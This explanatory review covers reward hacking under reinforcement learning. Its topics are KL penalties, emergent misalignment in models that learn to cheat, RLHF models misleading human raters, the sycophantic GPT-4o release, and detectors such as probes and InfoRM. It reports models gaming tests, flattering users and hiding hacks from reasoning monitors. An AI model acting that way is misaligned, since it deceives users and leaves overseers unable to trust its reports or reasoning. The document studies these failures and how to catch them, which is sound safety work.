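| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 0 | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 0.02 | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 0 | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 0 | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 0 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 0 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
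| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 0 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 0 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the highest-scoring run, the trading scenario accounted for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Some of the misbehaviour also had other causes. Training on the synthetic documents raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's study. When the researchers removed the loopholes and trained Olmo 7B in the same way, its score also drifted upwards.

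*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives stronger evidence for the spread because it averages four or five training runs per setting. Learning to cheat increased misalignment both when the prompt described the loopholes and when the model had trained on synthetic documents. Inoculation prompting reduced the effect in both cases. Training on documents designed to prevent the spread failed to do so, even though the model's behaviour suggested that it had absorbed the intended belief. But in Golechha's experiment, the worst results on the monitoring and trading tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, so inoculation prompting isn't reliable across setups.

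The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. The two Olmo 7B runs with the loopholes in the prompt scored almost the same with and without it. But in the follow-up by Golechha and colleagues, the penalty changed how Olmo 32B cheated. In three pairs of runs, the policy trained without the penalty mostly discussed the loophole in its written reasoning and then used it. The policy trained with the penalty tended to write an ordinary attempt at the problem and then submit a program that cheated. The policies that reasoned openly about cheating had significantly higher misalignment scores.

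The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because scores were also higher when the researchers kept it and lowered the policy's reward for reasoning that didn't match its code. They suggest that a model that reasons about cheating learns the behaviour more deeply, while one that cheats without mentioning it may have only memorized three tricks. This is still a hypothesis, because lowering the reward could have affected the policy in other ways.

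### Failures that follow no goal

Much of the worry about competent misbehaviour assumes that a capable model will pursue its wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, find that capable models often fail in a different way each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the average result, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1.

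The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half were clearly more incoherent, though about as accurate. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent when the questions were easy. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

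In a toy experiment, Hägele's group trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

These results count against the idea that a capable model's failures on long tasks usually serve a stable goal. As Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, the results are much weaker evidence about failures caused by a flawed reward. They believe the objective in their tasks had no meaningful flaw. They worry that if an objective were flawed, the resulting bias would come to dominate, because more capable models would eliminate the other errors. In the software task, they also measured error by how many tests the code failed, so an agent that cheated its way past every test would have had an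 error of zero.

The measure can also make a repeated, skilful act look incoherent. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of its attempts, always in the same way, and its designers want it never to cheat. If cheating scores 1 and honesty scores 0, the error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Error-incoherence is therefore 90%, even though every failure is the same competent trick. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* objects more generally that the "Hot Mess" experiments don't determine that paper's conclusion.

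Regularization should also affect the balance between bias and variance. A policy that has collapsed onto a single response has no variance, so all its error is bias, while one that keeps more of the reference model's variety will fail in more varied ways. Hägele's group compared finished models and didn't vary the KL penalty, so their results can't test this.

### Reasoning without a KL penalty

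Many reasoning models train on checkable answers with little or no KL penalty. Starting from a pretrained model still restrains them. Let z be a piece of written reasoning, p(z) the chance that the reference model answers correctly after writing it, and p̄ its overall success rate. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, endless training ideally ends at the reference model conditioned on being correct, as explained earlier. For the reasoning, this means

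π(z) = π0(z) × p(z) / p̄

Since p(z) can't exceed 1, no piece of reasoning becomes more than 1/p̄ times as likely as it was at the start. With a success rate p̄ of 2%, the limit is 50 times. Gibberish that the reference model would practically never write therefore remains very unlikely, even if it always leads to the right answer.

Real models have nevertheless gone further than this. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One contributor to the discussion in *The Unintelligibility is Ours* doubts that this is an efficient private language, since it repeats words for no apparent reason. The contributor suggests that o3's style drifted gradually, as a human language does, because nothing rewarded it for writing as people do. That fits the formula's limits, because real updates change parameters that many tokens share.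 Accidental changes of style can therefore build up, and a reward on the final answer creates no pressure to reverse them.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures the drift by comparing a trained model with a frozen "junior" model. The trained model's use of tokens moved further from the junior's under ordinary GRPO than under the paper's own method, which lets the junior take over the reasoning at any word boundary during training. With this method, reasoning that the junior can't continue is less likely to end in a correct answer, so readability affects the reward.

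Drift of this kind is easy to overestimate. An earlier study reported that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 often wrote illegible reasoning. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the measurement with a different company running the model, using 100 science questions and three answers to each. GPT-4o again graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of answers scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29%. The company used in the earlier study had probably been running a damaged version of R1.

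The original study's author accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the R1 results. In the original data, 71% of the answers with highly illegible reasoning were wrong. The author still thinks a model may make some use of illegible reasoning, and reports that legibility and correctness were barely correlated overall in a larger set of samples. R1 is also a poor test of training without a KL penalty, since Golechha's group lists DeepSeek among the developers that include one. The group doesn't know whether the leading closed laboratories do.

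The penalty may matter more when the reward doesn't depend on results. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on measures of their own certainty, which a model can raise without writing better programs. A small penalty (β = 0.005) moderately reduced the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

A KL penalty can also keep a model's reasoning readable even as that reasoning loses its connection to what the model does. Golechha and colleagues use this to explain why the reasoning of their cheating Olmo models looked ordinary. If a model can find the loophole without thinking about it in writing, its written reasoning has no effect on the reward, so the penalty pulls the reasoning back towards what the reference model would have written. The program still earns its 4 points for cheating, which easily outweighs the KL penalty on the code.

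## Are fluent failures harder to catch, and what catches them?

Fluent failures are harder to catch because the easiest checks to run look for unusual text, and a fluent failure looks like ordinary text. Anyone can recognize gibberish without knowing the subject. To recognize a confident falsehood, or a program that passes its tests without solving the problem, a reviewer needs to know the right answer or be looking for that particular fault. The table compares six checks that developers can run during or after training.

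| Check | Gibberish | Fluent failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | Catches random tokens, misses repetition | Misses it |
| KL alarm | Catches large departures | Misses changes that cost a few nats |
| Reading samples | Obvious in a few samples if common | Needs many samples and a reader who knows the answer |
| Human ratings | Ratings usually fall | Ratings may rise |
| Held-out evaluations | Most scores fall | Catches only the faults they test for |
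| Measures inside the model | Little evidence | Catch some known faults, fail on others |

### Checks for unlikely text

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model predicts badly. For a response y of T tokens, the perplexity under the reference model is

exp(−(1/T) ln π0(y))

which is 20 if the model is choosing evenly among 20 tokens at every step. Random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary have a perplexity of about 50,000 or more. The high-scoring string that Kwa's group found for the Starling reward model comes to about 24,000. Ordinary prose is far below either, so almost any threshold in between will separate them.

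A flattering answer easily passes a perplexity filter. If a 500-token answer opens with an agreement that the reference model would give 5% of the time and then continues naturally, the opening adds 3 nats to the whole answer, which raises its perplexity from 20.1 to 20.2.

The filter also misses some gibberish. After a long run of random digits, a language model predicts another digit. An even choice among ten digits has a perplexity of only 10, which is lower than that of prose, so the policy that filled its limit with random numbers could have passed. Developers can also reject text with unusually low perplexity, but this will remove lists, tables and standard phrases.

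A KL alarm warns developers when the policy's divergence from the reference model passes a limit. A limit meant to catch gibberish can be high, since twenty random tokens produce a divergence of at least 216 nats and the barely readable summaries from Stiennon's group were at about 250. With a limit of 50 nats, the alarm would not go off for the earlier policy that gives falsehoods 89% of the time, because its divergence is only 2.3 nats.

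A much lower limit still leaves a lot of room. Suppose one kind of answer makes up a share p of the reference model's output and a share q of the policy's. Then

KL(π‖π0) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

because sorting responses into two kinds can never increase the divergence between the distributions. If p is 1%, a limit of 4.6 nats allows the policy to give such answers every time. A limit of 1 nat allows 36%, and a limit of 0.1 nats still allows 8%.

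Averaging over prompts hides the change further. If users state a false belief in 2% of prompts, a policy that diverges by 3 nats on each of them to agree with the user adds only 0.06 nats to the average. Measuring the divergence on each prompt would help, but useful learning increases it too. Picking the best of ten answers has a divergence of 1.4 nats, and in the riddle from Gao's group that was enough to replace a rambling response with the right answer. The size of the divergence doesn't show whether a policy has learned to give better answers or to flatter.

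### Reading samples

If 1% of a policy's samples are gibberish, someone who reads 300 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. One is enough to signal a problem, because the reference model almost never writes gibberish.

Detecting a rise in fluent errors requires comparing the trained model with the reference model, because the reference model makes them too. In the earlier example, training with a strong penalty (β = 1) raised the share of falsehoods from 5% to 8%. Developers would need about 1,050 answers from each model, and readers who judged every answer accurately, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level.

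Readers sometimes misjudge answers, and training can make answers harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems, each with about 34 tests.

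The researchers used PPO to train small models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. They didn't know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct decisions. The last two pairs of columns show the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted and the share of all their judgments that were mistaken. The acceptance figures cover questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

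| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After | Mistaken judgments, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Raters put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes on the trained model, depending on the task and reward, so the result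 wasn't due to a few gullible people.

A rise in the share of wrong answers that raters accept can make a model appear to improve. If half of the model's answers are wrong both before and after training, raters who accept 41.0% of wrong answers will flag mistakes in 29.5% of all answers, while raters who accept 65.1% will flag only 17.5%. The number of mistakes found drops by about two fifths, although the model makes just as many.

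Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made them harder to follow, so raters relied on a few tests of their own. The trained model's wrong programs often passed those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% but typically failed the first test a rater tried.

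The programming result is partly due to the experiment's design. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that raters usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, and they chose the two-test reward to imitate this. A policy trained to pass simple tests will naturally fool people who use simple tests. The researchers defend the choice by showing that their reward correlated with raters' judgments (0.59) almost as strongly as raters' judgments correlated with one another (0.63). The question-answering results don't depend on this choice. When the researchers trained on correctness itself, the model became more accurate and misled raters far less often when it was wrong, so the flawed reward was responsible rather than reinforcement learning itself.

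Later studies that measured other things point the same way. The people who rated personal advice for Cheng, Lee and colleagues in 2025 preferred sycophantic answers, and the automated judge that Liu's group used in 2026 kept accepting made-up refusals. The choice of raters matters, which is encouraging. In Bhattacharjee's comparison, Chatbot Arena voters preferred answers that agreed with invalid moral claims, but raters from five countries did not.

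### Tests with known answers

Wen's group could detect the failure because they had answer keys for the questions and a full set of tests for each program. Training had used only the two simplest tests for each program. Approval rising while correctness stays level is a useful warning sign, and people can notice it without spotting the individual errors.

Some tests work without an answer key. To test for sycophancy, developers can ask the same question as a user who believes a claim and again as a user who denies it. A policy that agrees with both must be wrong at least once. However, developers can only design such a test for a fault they have already thought of.

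A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers train many candidate models and release the one with the best score, they are doing best-of-n selection on that test, and its errors begin to matter just as a reward model's do.

### The GPT-4o release

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed nearly every check OpenAI ran. The update included a new reward based on users' clicks, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thought the combination might have caused the problem. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

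Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm done by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mostly to track progress, but no release evaluation covered sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model.

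In the fourth check, in-house experts talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good scores and a successful trial, and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check on this fault. One of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data used for the new reward. If users click thumbs-up when a response agrees with them, a model trained on those clicks will do well in a trial that counts them. The experts' impressions were the only evidence against the launch that didn't depend on users' clicks.

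The newsletter Interconnects says OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and its account is sympathetic to the difficulty. Odd models are common during development, and it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one, so relying on an impression feels risky.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Public use revealed the fault that the tests had missed within a few days, but only because it was conspicuous and affected very many people.

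OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release checks and treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early trials of some releases and give direct feedback.

### Measures inside the model

If the text looks normal, the network's internal activity might still reveal the failure. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers built one to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a flawed output scored higher than a sound one in 99.3% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

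Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their programming model, and it did little better than guessing. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, since they tested many settings and reported the best result. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has learned two distinct modes, while a model that has drifted into writing convincing wrong programs may have no internal state that marks them as wrong. A detector's success on deliberately planted faults is therefore weak evidence that it will find faults that a flawed reward produces.

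Two other detectors are meant specifically for reward errors. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build theirs into the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response into a short list of numbers, S, before scoring it. Training maximizes

I(S; Y) − κ I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, Y records which response the rater preferred, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term keeps whatever predicts the rater's preference. The second, weighted by κ, discards everything else.

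The detector compares the policy's responses with those of the reference model in this compressed space. Let μ be the average position of the reference model's responses and C their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a response at position s is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − μ)

In one dimension, D² is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If the reference responses follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each response gets a p-value. The method flags responses with p below 0.01, and the share flagged measures how severe the reward hacking is.

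Miao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, so developers could use it to decide when to stop. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked lay far from the reference model's responses, while the same policy's other responses lay close to the reference model's. Simpler measures of distance did not separate the two groups. In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking, so the method requires training a special reward model first.

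Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look inside the policy instead. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. They define a layer's energy loss as

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the list, and average it over the tokens of a response. In the final layer, energy loss rose steadily during training in all the models they tested, and it rose furthest in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. Because it rises in ordinary training too, a single value means little without the fine-tuned reference model's value for comparison.

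Miao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. This fits faults such as padding and stock refusals, which are much the same whatever the user asks. But a sycophantic answer closely follows the user's stated beliefs, so the theorem gives no reason to expect high energy loss there.

The evidence for both detectors is mostly plots, which show clear separation but don't give a hit rate at a fixed rate of false alarms. False alarms matter because hacked responses may be rare. With a cutoff of 0.01, the InfoRM detector will flag about 1% of normal responses. If 1% of all responses are hacked and it finds every one, about half of its alarms will still be false. The false-alarm rate is also approximate, since the method first removes unusual reference responses to make the rest look more normal.

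The labels are a bigger limitation. GPT-4 looked for excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text. These faults occur in readable text, so the detectors catch more than gibberish, but developers already know about such faults and GPT-4 can recognize them. The experiments don't show whether either method would find a persuasive false argument that GPT-4 accepts.

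An outlier test may also miss sycophancy. If the reference model gives flattering falsehoods 5% of the time and the cutoff flags 1% of its output, the test flags at most a fifth of those falsehoods, and possibly none. A policy that gives the same falsehoods more often doesn't move any of them further from the reference model's outputs. InfoRM's filter doesn't remove the error either, because if raters prefer flattery, flattery predicts their preference and the first term of the objective keeps it.

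Both methods can also serve as penalties in training. With Llama2-7B and the InfoRM reward, GPT-4 compared a policy trained with a distance penalty to one trained with a KL penalty. On helpfulness, it preferred the distance-penalty policy in 57.0% of comparisons and the KL-penalty policy in 13.0%. On harmlessness, the split was 30.0% to 24.2%. In the energy-loss paper, the corresponding results for Llama3-8B were 59% to 11% on helpfulness and 46% to 21% on harmlessness. But a developer who penalizes a measure can no longer fully trust it to detect a fault, because training may lower the measure without removing the fault.

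### A penalty that hid the fault

Google has described a case in which this seems to have happened, where the measure was written reasoning. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and developers read that reasoning to check whether a model is exploiting its reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to one model's written reasoning.

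Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed the run to estimate how training affects written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

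Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 were mentioned in the reasoning and 11 were not. By the end there were 126 hacks, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would have shown a modest improvement, while the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the thoughts were hidden from the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although the comparison involves only two runs.

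A KL penalty puts gentler pressure on the same text, which may be why the reasoning of the cheating Olmo models described earlier looked ordinary. How much a monitor can rely on reasoning also depends on the model. Cheng notes that Gemini models have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that nobody knew how much control Gemini 3.1 Pro had at release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

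### Weakening the penalty on purpose

Since gibberish is easy to see, developers could run training once with a weak KL penalty to find out what the reward model gets wrong. They would then correct the reward model and train the real policy with a normal penalty.

The heavily optimized summaries from Stiennon's group suggest that optimizing harder can make a flaw in the objective easier to notice. Few readers would notice an unnecessary "What should I do?" in a summary, but it may come from the same kind of error as the obvious "pls halp" in the heavily optimized ones.

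The worked example shows the main objection. At β = 0.03, the policy produces only gibberish, so a developer would learn that one string scores far too high but nothing about the flattering falsehoods that a normal run exploits. Ziegler's experiment without a penalty had the same weakness. The output "easily easily easily" revealed that the sentiment classifier ignores coherence, which was obvious from its design, but not that the classifier made characters in a novel talk like satisfied customers.

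A moderately weak penalty would be more informative. In the example, detecting the extra falsehoods at β = 1 takes over a thousand answers from each model. At β = 0.1, where falsehoods make up 89% of the output and the text is still readable, ten from each would usually be enough. The most useful diagnostic run may therefore use a penalty just strong enough to keep the text readable, because this exaggerates the fluent errors. Someone still has to recognize the answers as wrong, but a pattern such as agreeing with every user is much easier to spot than a single false statement.

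Developers could also correct the scoring errors one at a time, retraining after each correction. If they correct the score of the gibberish in the example and retrain at β = 0.03, nearly all the output becomes flattering falsehoods. A real model may produce many different strings of gibberish that need correcting before anything readable appears. Each run also reveals very little if the policy collapses, since Ziegler's produced the same line in all six printed samples. Several runs with different random seeds would probably reveal more, but would take more compute. If the model is an agent that can use tools, these runs would also need strict isolation, because a weak penalty may exaggerate harmful actions as well as harmless ones.

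The closest tested method, from Xu's group, trains the reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n sampling picks. Best-of-n stays close to the reference model, so these responses were mostly readable exploits. The corrected reward model still held up when a policy moved 114 nats away with no penalty. That suggests correcting readable errors can protect against more extreme ones, at least for summaries of Reddit posts. It is not evidence that correcting gibberish protects against readable errors. Another version of the idea is to repeat rounds of new labels and training, and in the simulated experiments on iterated RLHF the benefit levelled off after about three rounds.

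Finding gibberish doesn't always require a full training run. Kwa's group found some without using a policy, by searching directly for token strings that the reward model scored highly. But this kind of search finds whatever scores highest, however unlikely the text is, so it provides even less evidence about fluent errors than a training run with a weak penalty.

### Letting a rater stop the run

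In both of OpenAI's best-known accidents, people apparently saw the problem but had no power to act on it. In 2019, labelers read the explicit text that the reversed reward produced, and in 2025, expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o. Ziegler's group suggested an Andon cord, which would let any labeler halt training.

The argument for letting raters pause a training run is that a false alarm wastes only some hours of computing time, since developers can save the run's state and resume it later, while a missed fault can ruin the whole run or reach users. It matters that every rater has this power because a fault may appear on only a few prompts, which only a few raters will see, and an average over all ratings would hide their objections.

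False alarms would be frequent, though. If 60 raters each have a 1% chance of stopping the run by mistake on a given day, the run will stop on about 45% of days. Each halt should therefore trigger a quick review of the flagged samples, and a second rater might have to agree before training stops.

A cord like this works best against faults that people recognize, such as gibberish or obscenity. The raters in Wen's experiment accepted most of the wrong arguments, often with full confidence, so they would have had no reason to pull it. The cord also requires people to read the output during training. When a program checks the answers, as in much current training on mathematics and code, there may be no raters, and developers would have to assign staff to read samples during the run.
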